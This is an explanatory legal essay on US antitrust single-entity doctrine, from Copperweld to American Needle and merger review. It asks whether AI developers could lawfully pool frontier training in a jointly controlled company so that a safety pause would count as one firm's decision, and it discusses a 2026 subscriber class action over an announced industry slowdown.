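# Single-entity doctrine and jointly controlled frontier AI development: Copperweld, American Needle and merger review

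## Why AI developers might pool training in one company, and the law that applies

The single-entity doctrine in United States antitrust law determines when two or more legally separate companies count as one actor. This matters because the law is strict with competitors that agree to limit output, but mostly leaves a single firm free to decide how much it makes and when. Rival manufacturers that meet to set next year's production volumes are clearly separate actors, while a company and the subsidiary it wholly owns and directs are clearly one. Companies that several competitors own together are harder to classify. The Supreme Court's two leading decisions, *Copperweld* (1984) and *American Needle* (2010), reached opposite results on different facts.

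The heads of several leading AI developers have publicly called for slower development, and one of those developers, Anthropic, has explained why stopping alone would achieve little. An agreement to slow down together would be an agreement among rivals, the kind that draws antitrust scrutiny. If the developers instead moved their training into one company that they jointly controlled, and that company decided to stop, the decision might count as that of a single firm under the single-entity doctrine.

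### Frontier training and the reluctance to stop first

Frontier training produces the most capable AI models of the day. A developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialized chips, adjusting the model's internal numbers along the way, and then trains the model further on particular tasks. The chips and the power to run them are scarce and expensive, so only a handful of companies train at the largest scale. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs, makes Grok. A pause is a decision to stop or delay training or releasing more capable models.

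The argument for a pause is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than regulation and research on keeping AI systems under control. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites measurements by METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, according to which the length of software task that AI systems can finish on their own doubles roughly every four months. Felstead, a legal researcher who works on antitrust and AI, was responding to an essay from the Anthropic Institute about "recursive self-improvement", the prospect of an AI system that designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic thought that nobody had reached that point yet, but that rare faults in today's models could compound as the models build later ones. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also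 conceded that the present rate of progress might level off.

The condition about other developers is the important part. Anthropic reasoned that if it stopped alone, another company would become the front-runner and the world would be no closer to deciding what to do. The least cautious developers might catch up, which could leave everyone less safe. Amanda Askell and others, in work that Felstead cites, describe this as a collective action problem in which all developers would be better off cooperating, but each believes it does better by carrying on. Experience so far fits this description. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

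Shopkeepers face the same problem on a smaller scale. A shop that closes on Sundays while its neighbors stay open loses Sunday's customers, and perhaps some of Monday's. If every shop on the street closed on Sundays, none would lose trade to another, but the owners, who are competitors, would first have to agree to close.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down, with a three-point plan he described as "pacing the frontier", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed the same day. Amodei recognized the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver, which met early resistance in Washington. Within a week, subscribers had sued all four companies.

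### The statutes and the two standards of review

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read the words as covering only unreasonable restraints. A violation also requires at least two independent actors. Lawyers call it concerted action when separate decision-makers with separate economic interests join together, and unilateral conduct when one firm decides for itself. If the owners of a town's two bakeries agree to bake fewer loaves so that the price goes up, they violate Section 1. An owner who decides on her own to bake less does not, even if the price rises by just as much.

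Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to single firms, but it forbids monopolizing, and being large is not enough to break it. A bakery may legally win all of a town's customers by making better bread, but it probably breaks the law if it keeps them by paying the only local mill not to sell flour to new bakeries.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act, passed in 1914, forbids acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". The word "may" means that the government need not wait for the harm to happen. If one of the two bakers offers to buy the other, the government can ask a court to stop the sale before it closes. Section 7 can also apply if the two bakers put all their ovens into a new company and each take half the shares.

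A court that finds an agreement under Section 1 must still decide whether the restraint is unreasonable, which it does in one of two main ways. Under the per se rule, the court condemns certain types of agreement without examining their effects or the reasons for them. Price-fixing is the standard example. Once a plaintiff proves that the two bakers agreed on the price of a loaf, the bakers cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was fair. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, in which the court weighs the harm to competition against the benefit. The plaintiff must show substantial harm. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit. If the two bakers bought a delivery van together and agreed on when each could use it, a court would consider whether the van let them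 serve more customers, and would very likely allow the arrangement.

The choice of legal standard often decides the case. Defendants frequently win under the rule of reason because proving harm in a properly defined market is slow and expensive for the plaintiff. Under the per se rule, they can argue little except that they never agreed.

### How a court could read an agreement to pause

In a contract pause, independent developers agree to pause but remain separate firms. Formally, this is an agreement among competitors not to make or release products for a time. Felstead's central point is that a court could treat it as an output restriction, which harms buyers by leaving them less to buy. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits among competitors under the per se rule because such agreements are so likely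 to harm competition.

Developers might defend a pause by pointing out that every existing model would stay on sale, but older cases give that defense limited support. Car dealers around Detroit agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and some evenings. This left just as many cars for sale, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found the agreement unlawful, and a federal appeals court largely upheld the finding in 1992. A closer comparison is the government's 1969 suit accusing the four big American carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. The companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory, but the Justice Department plainly thought that an agreement to slow a technology could violate Section 1.

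The developers' antitrust exposure depends on the design of their scheme. Felstead analyzes one by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a test, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models. The developers then investigate the capability, find ways to contain it, and resume work once the models meet predefined safety thresholds.

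In the loosest version of the scheme, each developer decides for itself whether to stop, and only public pressure pushes it to. Felstead sees little legal risk there because Section 1 requires an agreement, although he accepts Anthropic's point that a lone pause achieves little. A formal agreement to pause is much riskier because the developers commit themselves to curtail supply. A court could treat that as a "naked" restraint, meaning one that serves no purpose beyond limiting competition, and apply the per se rule. In an intermediate version, each developer signs its own contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this more defensible because the developers sign nothing with one another. But one developer's failed test would still stop the others' work, and a court may give that more weight than the form of the contracts.

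A pause among developers would probably not last unless they committed to it, notified one another, checked compliance and punished defection. But those same steps would let a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were, so a pause without them would be safer in court.

The per se rule might not apply to a safety pause in AI, despite the parallel with output limits. Courts reserve the rule for types of agreement they know well, and no court has ruled on such a pause. In *Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised football games because sports teams must cooperate to produce any games at all. AI developers would struggle to use that reasoning, since each can build a model without the others. Felstead accepts that a court might be more lenient toward monitored pauses that only a failed test can trigger, because the risks are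 catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the agreement. The developers would also have to defend the pause on safety grounds, which the Supreme Court has been unwilling to accept as a reason for competing less.

A company's lawyers consider the consequences of an antitrust suit as well as the odds of winning it. A plaintiff who wins recovers three times its damages, class actions tend to follow, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to. Felstead thinks these risks deter agreements that might survive in court. He argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that uncertainty about antitrust, real and perceived, already discourages labs from working together on safety.

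### The class action of September 2026

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed suit on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, seeking to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs are users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

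The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for a service that improves, and that the subscription is worth less if the main rivals agree to improve their services more slowly than competition would have made them. As evidence of an agreement, they rely mainly on September 12, when Amodei's essay appeared and the heads of the other three companies endorsed it within the day. They also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

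The plaintiffs will probably find the agreement the hardest thing to prove. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff under Section 1 has had to plead facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and rivals who act alike have not necessarily agreed. The companies can argue that four executives expressed similar opinions in public, which is lawful, while the plaintiffs can argue that one executive proposed a joint slowdown and three competitors accepted. Much may depend on whether any company then changed its plans and on what the executives said to one another in private.

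The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of an agreement. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The case has so far moved on procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves on October 27 (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI split off (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling does not decide whether the four companies agreed to anything or, if they did, whether the agreement was unlawful.

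### Proposals to pool frontier development

The plaintiffs accept that one company may slow down alone, and a jointly controlled developer would try to qualify as one company. Pooling would also make a pause easier to verify. Developers who have promised to pause must check that the others have stopped, which Felstead expects to be technically difficult. A developer that has handed its chips and training staff to a common company has much less capacity to keep training in secret. A pool would still bind only its members, so a company formed by American developers would leave foreign rivals free to continue. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include participation by well-resourced labs in several countries.

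The idea that rivals might stop racing and join forces predates the events of 2026. OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, covers what the company would do if another project neared artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. If that project shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project", as *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and does not mention a joint company or shared ownership. The clause is unilateral as a statement of OpenAI's own intentions, but once the other project accepted the help, there would be two parties and an understanding that one of them would stop competing.

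Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further in 2023 and proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. Governments would support a single secure institution, the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. Because states would create the consortium and forbid the alternatives, developers would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

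A private company that the developers own and control would go well beyond one firm's promise to help another, but it would have no treaty or statute behind it, so ordinary antitrust law would apply to it in full.

### Four developers and four arrangements

Four hypothetical developers, A, B, C and D, each train their own frontier models on their own computers, sell a chatbot subscription, and compete with one another for customers. All four want a pause, but none will go first. They could arrange a pause in four ways.

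| Arrangement | Who trains frontier models | Who decides on the pause | What stays separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract pause | A, B, C and D, each for itself | All four, by agreement | The four firms |
| Partial pool | A joint training company, and also each of the four | The joint company for its own training, each developer for the rest | Each developer's own training, products, customers and profits |
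| Full training pool | Only the joint company | The joint company, which the four control | Products, customers and profits |
| Full merger | One combined firm | That firm's management | Nothing |

In a partial pool, the four developers become parents (owners) of a joint training company but keep training their own frontier models. If the joint company stops training, the parents' own training continues until they stop it too. In a full training pool, they move all frontier training, and the computing for it, into the company they jointly control. A, B, C and D then take finished models from it and keep selling rival products to their own customers. A full merger puts all four under one owner with one stream of profit, so none of them could gain from another's delay.

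Moving from a pause agreed by contract towards a full merger might take the pause outside Section 1. Each step leaves the developers with fewer separate interests, which should make the pause look more like one firm's decision. But it also removes more of the competition among them, which the government would examine under Section 7 before letting them combine.

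## Copperweld: why one firm cannot conspire with itself

The argument that a jointly controlled developer could decide on its own to pause starts from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984). The Court held that a company cannot conspire with its wholly owned subsidiary under Section 1, even though the two are separate legal persons. Before then, the Court's opinions had for decades let plaintiffs treat such companies as conspirators.

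### The letter that cost Independence Tube its mill

In 1972 Copperweld bought Regal Tube, a Chicago maker of steel tubing, from Lear Siegler. Lear Siegler had run Regal as a division with no separate legal existence. Copperweld instead put Regal's assets into a new corporation and held all the shares. As part of the sale, Lear Siegler promised not to compete with Regal in the United States for five years.

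David Grohne, a former president of the Regal division, founded Independence Tube to compete with his old business while he was a corporate officer at Lear Siegler. In December 1972 the new company ordered a tubing mill from a supplier called Yoder. Copperweld's lawyer had advised that the promise not to compete did not bind Grohne, but that a court might stop him if he used Regal's trade secrets. The lawyer also supplied a letter to send to anyone who dealt with Grohne, warning that Copperweld would be "greatly concerned" if he entered the market and would take any steps necessary to protect its rights.

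Yoder accepted the order on February 19, 1973, received the letter, and backed out two days later. Another supplier also received a warning but delivered a mill anyway. Independence began operating in September 1974, nine months later than it could have with Yoder's mill. Copperweld had also repeatedly contacted banks considering financing the new company.

Independence sued Copperweld, Regal and Yoder in 1976. It dropped a claim of attempted monopolization before trial, so its antitrust case depended on proving a conspiracy under Section 1. The jury found that Yoder had not conspired, which left a conspiracy only between Copperweld and its subsidiary, Regal. It awarded $2,499,009, which the court trebled to $7,497,027.

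The federal appeals court in Chicago was uneasy about this, since a company and its division could have done the same thing without liability. It still upheld the award, because it held that a parent and subsidiary could conspire if there was "enough separation" between them. The trial judge had told the jury to consider, among other things, whether the two had separate managers, offices, clients and bank accounts.

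### The older doctrine of conspiracy within one enterprise

The verdict rested on the intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine, under which common ownership alone did not protect affiliated companies from a charge of conspiring with one another.

The intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine grew out of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1947). Morris Markin controlled a Michigan taxicab manufacturer. The government alleged that by 1932 he had also gained control of the three largest taxi operators in Chicago, along with operators in New York, Pittsburgh and Minneapolis. It alleged that these operators had to buy their cabs from Markin's factory, which shut other manufacturers out of 86 percent of the Chicago market and all of Pittsburgh's. It also alleged that his Chicago companies had agreed not to compete for contracts to carry rail passengers between stations.

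Markin's side argued that all this took place within one integrated business. The Court said that companies under common ownership could conspire to restrain trade "as readily" as independent ones. It was deciding only whether the complaint, if true, described a violation. The government then failed to prove its allegations at trial, and the Court affirmed the judgment for the defendants in a second *United States v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1949). Later courts still quoted the 1947 opinion.

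Four years after that opinion, in *Kiefer-Stewart Co. v. Joseph E. Seagram & Sons*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to Seagram and Calvert, two subsidiaries of the same distiller. Both had refused to supply liquor to Indiana wholesalers that would not keep to their maximum resale prices. Calvert had at first been willing to supply Kiefer-Stewart without that condition, but then told the wholesaler that it had "to go along with Seagram". The two companies argued that they could not conspire because they were parts of a single business. The Court rejected the argument in a short paragraph citing *Yellow Cab*, and added that the rule applied especially to companies that "hold themselves out as competitors".

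By 1984 the doctrine had many critics, and the federal government no longer relied on it. The Justice Department supported Copperweld before the U.S. Supreme Court, while more than two dozen states supported Independence. Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a five-justice majority, argued that earlier courts had misread *Yellow Cab*. In his account, common ownership did not protect Markin's companies because Markin had allegedly acquired them illegally, to restrain trade. *Kiefer-Stewart* was the one case in which the doctrine might have been necessary to the result, and the Court had adopted it there without analysis. Even that result could be justified on another ground, because one of the subsidiaries had pressed other wholesalers into following the price ceiling, and it could conspire with them because they were outsiders.

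After losing *Kiefer-Stewart*, Seagram turned its subsidiaries into divisions, which also helped Burger's argument. He reasoned that if a company could avoid liability by changing its legal structure, the doctrine was punishing a form of organization rather than a threat to competition.

### From separate firms to a single firm with many parts

The U.S. Supreme Court based its rule on the difference between Section 1 and Section 2 of the Sherman Act. A single firm's conduct violates the Act only if it threatens monopoly. Congress did not want to discourage hard competition, which can look like a restraint of trade, as when an efficient firm takes a weaker firm's dissatisfied customers.

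Agreements between separate firms get stricter treatment because they remove what the majority called "independent centers of decisionmaking" and suddenly combine economic power that had served separate interests. If a town's two bakers agree to bake fewer loaves, for example, neither has to worry any longer that the other will bake more. This is why courts condemn price-fixing outright. The majority noted, however, that courts judge mergers and joint ventures under the rule of reason because these can make firms more efficient.

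Burger reasoned that coordination inside one firm does not cause the same loss. If the baker's production manager and sales manager agree to reduce output, the town does not lose an independent competitor, because neither manager was running a competing bakery. The officers of one company therefore cannot form a Section 1 conspiracy with one another merely by carrying out its policies, though Burger noted that many lower courts made an exception for officers acting on their own behalf. Nor can a company conspire with its unincorporated divisions, which it creates to divide up its work and which pursue its interests.

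The majority thought that a wholly owned subsidiary's separate corporate charter made no difference to competition. Parent and subsidiary have "a complete unity of interest", because the parent is the only shareholder and the subsidiary acts for the parent's benefit. Burger compared them to a team of horses with a single driver. Any "agreement" between them adds nothing, since they already had a common purpose.

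This holds even if the parent does not exercise its control. The parent may leave the subsidiary alone for years, but it can step in at any moment if the subsidiary stops serving the parent's interests. The majority therefore rejected the appeals court's test, at least for wholly owned subsidiaries. Separate offices, officers and bank accounts only show how the parent has chosen to arrange its own business. Regal, for example, had been a division of Lear Siegler for four years before becoming Copperweld's subsidiary, and nothing in the record suggested that incorporation had made it a greater threat to competitors.

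Copperweld's reasoning depends more on whose interests the subsidiary serves than on who manages it day to day. A parent that owns every share can delegate almost everything and remain one firm with its subsidiary. The Court did not address whether close supervision could make a parent one firm with a company that has other shareholders.

### The gap in Section 1 and Stevens's dissent

The U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted that its reading left a "gap" in the Act, which it attributed to a deliberate choice by Congress. Section 1 applies if two tubing makers, each with a fifth of the market, agree to cut output. It does not apply if a single maker with two-fifths of the market makes the same cut, even though buyers may suffer just as much, and courts would rarely call a firm with that share a monopolist under Section 2. Section 1 would not need to mention a contract, combination or conspiracy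 if it covered every unreasonable restraint. Reviewing the reasonableness of everything a single firm does would also discourage firms from competing.

Burger doubted that the gap was very large. The government can still challenge the acquisition that brings companies under one owner, and the combined firm remains subject to Section 2 and to Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. He claimed that none of the Court's past findings of antitrust liability would have come out differently without the intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine. He thought that abandoning it would end treble damages for ordinary business torts, such as interfering with a rival's contract, that plaintiffs had presented as antitrust violations.

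Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. He pointed out that the Court had endorsed the intra-enterprise conspiracy doctrine at least seven times and that Congress had left it alone for four decades. He agreed that a parent should be free to integrate its subsidiary into its business, but thought the rule of reason already protected that. In his view, Copperweld's letter was meant to keep out a new competitor and had nothing to do with running Regal efficiently.

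Stevens's economic argument is harder to dismiss. He wrote that market power hurts buyers whether one firm has it or two firms acquire it by agreement. If anything, the single firm may be more dangerous, because members of a cartel must police one another and a single firm need not. For the same reason, developers who pooled their training would find a pause easier to enforce. Stevens saw this kind of advantage as a reason for more antitrust scrutiny.

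Stevens also argued from the statute's history. The "trusts" that gave antitrust law its name were groups of affiliated corporations under common control, and Congress named them in Section 1. He found it strange that the modern arrangements most like those trusts should escape the section. Burger replied that the legislators had been attacking combinations formed to restrain trade, and had said nothing against what lawfully affiliated companies did later. Senator John Sherman himself had distinguished the "unlawful combination" from the "lawful and useful" one.

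The majority did not really contest Stevens's point about market power, and relied instead on the text of the statute, which requires more than one actor. Stevens accepted that a company and its division do not meet that requirement, so he had to explain why a subsidiary should be different. He argued that companies choose subsidiaries for real advantages, such as lower taxes, and can reasonably bear some antitrust risk in return. That position is coherent, but it makes liability for the same conduct depend on why the company chose a legal form, which has little to do with competition. The majority has the better argument on this point, even though its rule leaves some harmful conduct by single firms outside Section 1.

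### Part ownership, and companies combined to end competition

In *Copperweld*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered only a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, and expressly left open when a parent might conspire with a company "it does not completely own". The two had a unity of interest because the parent was the subsidiary's only shareholder. A training company owned by developers A, B, C and D would have four shareholders, each with its own customers and profits, so the decision does not settle whether the four and their company would be one firm.

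The decision also protects only what companies do once they are lawfully under one owner. Burger wrote that an "initial acquisition of control" will always be open to challenge under Section 1 of the Sherman Act and Section 7 of the Clayton Act. Independence had not challenged Copperweld's purchase of Regal, but others have successfully challenged combinations of competitors.

The clearest example Burger cited was *Northern Securities Company v. United States* (1904). The Great Northern and the Northern Pacific were competing railroads running from the Great Lakes region to the Pacific coast. In 1896 the U.S. Supreme Court had blocked a plan to give Great Northern's shareholders half the stock of the reorganized Northern Pacific. Five years later James J. Hill, J. P. Morgan and their associates arranged for shareholders of both railroads to exchange their stock for shares in a new holding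 company, which ended up with more than nine-tenths of the Northern Pacific's stock and more than three-fourths of the Great Northern's.

The Court held, five to four, that the arrangement was itself an illegal combination because the holding company's main purpose was to end competition between the railroads. It upheld an order barring the company from voting the railroads' stock and the railroads from paying it dividends. Four justices in the majority read the Act as forbidding even reasonable restraints, a view the Court later abandoned. The fifth, David Brewer, thought it allowed reasonable restraints but still condemned a company created to combine two competitors. The Hill and Morgan plan went further than a training pool would, since it gave the former rivals' shareholders a stake in one common company.

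*Yellow Cab* extends the point to what the companies do after they combine. Burger explained that the Court could also condemn the later conduct of Markin's companies because his alleged acquisitions were illegal. Affiliation was no defense because it was allegedly one of the ways the companies carried out their plan not to compete. Members of a combination that was unlawful from the start cannot cite their common ownership to excuse later restraints, but if the combination is lawful and one parent owns everything, their later coordination is the conduct of one firm.

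Some purchases of competitors pass this test. In *United States v. Columbia Steel Co.* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed United States Steel to buy Consolidated, a steel fabricator, and distinguished *Yellow Cab* because it found no specific intent to restrain trade unreasonably. Intent would be a difficult issue for developers who formed a company mainly so that it could stop training, because their plan to pause would be evidence of why they had combined. A court would have to decide whether a pause for safety was the kind of restraint that made the combination unlawful.

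## American Needle: why the NFL's licensing company was not a single firm

*Copperweld* concerned a company with one owner. A generation later, in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010), the National Football League (NFL) argued that its 32 teams and the company they jointly owned to license their logos were a single firm. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in an opinion by Justice Stevens, who had dissented in *Copperweld*.

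### The exclusive license for team hats

The NFL is an association of 32 professional football teams. Each team has its own owners and managers and owns its name, colors, logo and trademarks. In 1963 the teams formed a company, National Football League Properties (NFL Properties), to license their logos and trademarks to makers of caps, jerseys and other goods. The teams gave most of the revenue to charity or shared it equally.

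For decades NFL Properties licensed several hat makers at once, including American Needle, which held a license for more than 20 years. In December 2000 the teams voted to let NFL Properties grant exclusive licenses, and the company invited bids. Reebok won a ten-year exclusive license to make hats for all 32 teams. American Needle lost the bidding, and NFL Properties did not renew its license when it ran out in 2001.

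American Needle sued in 2004 under Sections 1 and 2. It argued that because each team owned its own logo, the joint decision to license all the logos to one hat maker was an agreement among 32 separate businesses. The NFL replied that Section 1 did not apply because the teams, the league and NFL Properties were one enterprise when they licensed logos. The trial judge, James Moran, agreed in 2007. He found that the teams had integrated their licensing so thoroughly that they were a single entity in that part of their business, and he dismissed the Section 2 claim as well.

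The federal appeals court in Chicago affirmed. Kanne (2008), in *American Needle Inc. v. National Football League*, wrote for the court that a league might be one firm for some purposes and a group of firms for others, so judges should consider "one facet of a league at a time". But he gave little weight to whether the teams could have competed in licensing their logos, because even an ordinary firm contains competing interests. Because no team can produce a football game by itself, he concluded that the teams were also a single source of economic power when they promoted football, and he regarded the sale of licensed hats as promotion.

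The last step is the weak one because, although two teams must cooperate to play a game, the Saints do not need the Colts' help to sell a Saints hat.

### The test for concerted action

The Supreme Court's test is whether an agreement joins "separate economic actors pursuing separate economic interests". Such an agreement is concerted action covered by Section 1, because it deprives the market of independent centers of decision-making, and with them actual or potential competition. The Court thought the phrase "single entity" a little misleading, because the test does not depend on whether the businesses look like one company.

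Potential competition matters in this test because businesses that have always acted together may never have competed. Suppose two bakers have sold their bread through the same stall for 20 years and have never undercut each other. Either could still open her own stall, so an agreement not to do so deprives their customers of possible competition.

Under this approach, legal form does not settle whether companies are one actor. Two corporations can be a single actor, as Copperweld and its wholly owned subsidiary were. Stevens also cited a 1975 case about an Atlanta bank that sponsored a group of suburban banks. The law limited how much of their stock the Atlanta bank could hold, but the bank ran them much like branches and had never set them up as competitors, so the Court did not require them to compete. One corporation can also be a means for several actors to cooperate, a point for which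 Stevens relied mainly on a case about mattresses.

In the Supreme Court case *United States v. Sealy, Inc.* (1967), the government challenged how Sealy licensed its brand. Sealy owned the trademarks, and independent manufacturers in different parts of the country made the mattresses. Sealy promised each manufacturer an exclusive territory, and the manufacturer promised not to make or sell Sealy products outside it. If Sealy had imposed these territories on its licensees for its own purposes, courts would have treated them more leniently than an agreement among competitors to divide the market.

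But the roughly 30 licensees owned nearly all of Sealy's stock, and every director had to be a stockholder or a licensee's nominee. Between board meetings, an executive committee made up of Sealy's president and five licensees ran the company. So when Sealy granted or took away a territory, the licensees were deciding where their fellow manufacturers could sell.

Sealy answered that its directors wore a "Sealy hat" when they acted for the company. The Court replied that it cared about who was acting, not "the label of their hats". It accepted that the licensees wanted Sealy to do well, although they wanted this only up to a point because, as manufacturers, they had to pay Sealy royalties. The Court held the territories illegal per se, partly because the licensees had also used Sealy to fix retail prices.

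Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented. Sealy did research, gave its licensees technical help, advertised the brand and competed with larger bedding companies, and the government conceded that it was not a mere facade. Harlan thought Sealy could have its own reasons for assigning territories, and he would have applied the rule of reason. His description of Sealy was fair, so the decision shows that a jointly owned company can do a great deal of real work and still be its owners' instrument when it makes a particular decision. A training company owned by AI developers would also do real work, and its owners would also be its customers.

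### The NFL's arguments and the Court's replies

NFL teams compete for fans, ticket sales, players and coaches. The Supreme Court found that they were also potential competitors in licensing, because a hat maker could see the Saints and the Colts as two possible suppliers of valuable trademarks. When the teams agreed to sell through one company to one hat maker, they removed that potential competition.

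The NFL argued that forming NFL Properties was like a merger, after which the teams had a single outlet for their brands. Stevens replied that the teams could not take an agreement outside Section 1 by giving it a company name. They were still separate businesses, each seeking to maximize its own profit, and their interests in licensing were not necessarily the same.

There was evidence that they did not. The Dallas Cowboys had challenged the joint arrangement in court in the 1990s, alleging that a few teams brought in most of the licensing revenue and that many licensees wanted only those teams' logos. The Cowboys settled before any court ruled on their antitrust claims. Their complaint is understandable, since under equal sharing a team whose hats sold well received no more than a team whose hats hardly sold.

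The NFL also pointed out that the teams had licensed their logos together since 1963 and had promoted the league as one brand. Stevens answered that a long history of acting together does not protect an agreement from Section 1, since the lack of competition may be a result of the agreement. He added that a common purpose does not protect an agreement either, because the members of an illegal cartel usually have one too, at the expense of everyone outside it.

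The Court may have been mistaken when it wrote that the teams made their own licensing arrangements before 1963. In *The Application of the Sherman Act to Joint Ventures*, Werden (2011), a Justice Department economist writing in his own name, found no reliable evidence that any team had licensed merchandise before 1959. He reports that a company owned by the cowboy actor Roy Rogers then handled licensing for all the teams until 1963. If he is right, the teams may never have competed in this market. That would not change the result under the Court's test, which also protects potential competition, but it makes the lost competition more hypothetical than the opinion suggests.

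The appeals court had accepted the argument that there would be no NFL football without cooperation. Stevens answered that nuts and bolts are useless without each other, yet an agreement between a nut maker and a bolt maker is still subject to Section 1. The need to cooperate may show that an agreement is reasonable, but not that there was no agreement. He also doubted that the teams needed to sell hats together to play football. And he objected to defining the product as "NFL football", because the members of any cartel could say that they had to cooperate to make the "cartel product".

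The last argument was that the teams shared the revenue. If that were enough, Stevens wrote, rivals could avoid antitrust law by selling all their products through a joint company and dividing the profits. He was drawing on an opinion that Justice Sonia Sotomayor had written as an appeals judge in a similar case about baseball logos. Two competing bakers, for example, could sell all their bread through a shop they owned together and set the price jointly.

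Stevens added that a joint venture with one management is generally a better way to run a cartel, because its members have less opportunity to cheat. He had made a similar point in his *Copperweld* dissent, but here he wrote for a unanimous Court. AI developers who pooled their training to make a pause easier to enforce could therefore expect a court to be suspicious of that advantage.

### Why NFL Properties' own decisions were a closer question

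The agreement among the 32 teams was plainly concerted action. The Supreme Court considered it a "closer" question whether decisions by NFL Properties were too, because NFL Properties was a separate corporation with its own management and the teams shared most of its revenue equally.

Courts normally treat an agreement inside a firm as the firm's own act, because they presume that the people who run its parts are all trying to maximize the profits of the whole. Stevens wrote that in rare cases this presumption fails, because the people who make the agreement are acting on interests separate from the firm's. The agreement may then be concerted action even though it is made entirely inside one company.

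NFL Properties was not a single firm. Every team still owned its trademarks and could decide at any point to license them separately, and some had tried to withdraw from the arrangement. The teams made the licensing decisions, and each had an interest in both its share of NFL Properties' profits and the profits of its own separate business.

Suppose a joint license would bring NFL Properties $32 million, or $1 million for each team, and that the Cowboys could earn $3 million by licensing their logo alone. A manager who cared only about NFL Properties' profits would want to keep the Cowboys in the joint license. The Cowboys' owner would compare $1 million with $3 million and in most years might prefer to leave. The other owners also have their own teams' profits to consider, so their votes are a bargain among businesses with different interests. This is why the Court called NFL Properties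 "an instrumentality" of the teams, the term it had used for Sealy.

Werden criticizes parts of this reasoning. The Court said that NFL Properties, unlike an ordinary corporation, in effect needed more than a bare majority of the owners to make licensing decisions. But no lower court had found this, and the company's articles of incorporation did not address it. It is also common for owners to vote in their own interest, as shareholders in any public company do.

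Werden also doubts that the teams were as free as the Court assumed. In 1982 most of them had put their trademarks into a trust, which gave NFL Properties the exclusive right to license them. The trust could be changed or dissolved only if three-quarters of the participating teams agreed, so on paper a dissatisfied team could not leave on its own.

This weakens the Court's account of how easily the teams could have left the arrangement. Enough teams acting together could still have ended it, but the owners of almost any joint company can agree to dissolve it, so that power cannot be what makes a joint company's conduct concerted action. The stronger ground for the decision is that the teams remained separate businesses with separately owned brands, which hat makers could have licensed one at a time.

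### The government's "effectively merged" test

The FTC and the Justice Department first advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case. Once the Court took it, they supported American Needle but did not accept its whole argument. American Needle contended that the teams could never be a single entity because they had separate owners. The NFL wanted to be treated as a single entity in nearly every antitrust case, including disputes over where teams could locate and how they employed players.

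The government proposed a position between the two in the Department of Justice's *American Needle, Inc. v. NFL*, a brief filed in September 2009. Joint owners and their company would count as a single entity for a particular decision only if two things were true:

- The owners have "effectively merged" the activity in question, so that no actual or potential competition remains in it, either among themselves or between them and the joint company.
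- The decision does not significantly affect actual or potential competition among them, or between them and the joint company, outside the merged activity.

The condition about outside competition adapts *Copperweld* to companies with several owners. A parent and its wholly owned subsidiary do not compete with each other, so their decisions about one part of their business cannot suppress competition between them in another. The owners of a joint venture may well compete elsewhere, and they can use the venture to soften that competition. The government gave the example of a joint venture that sells its owners an input they need to make their products. By charging an inflated price for the input, the venture could raise every owner's costs at once and so help them raise prices to the public.

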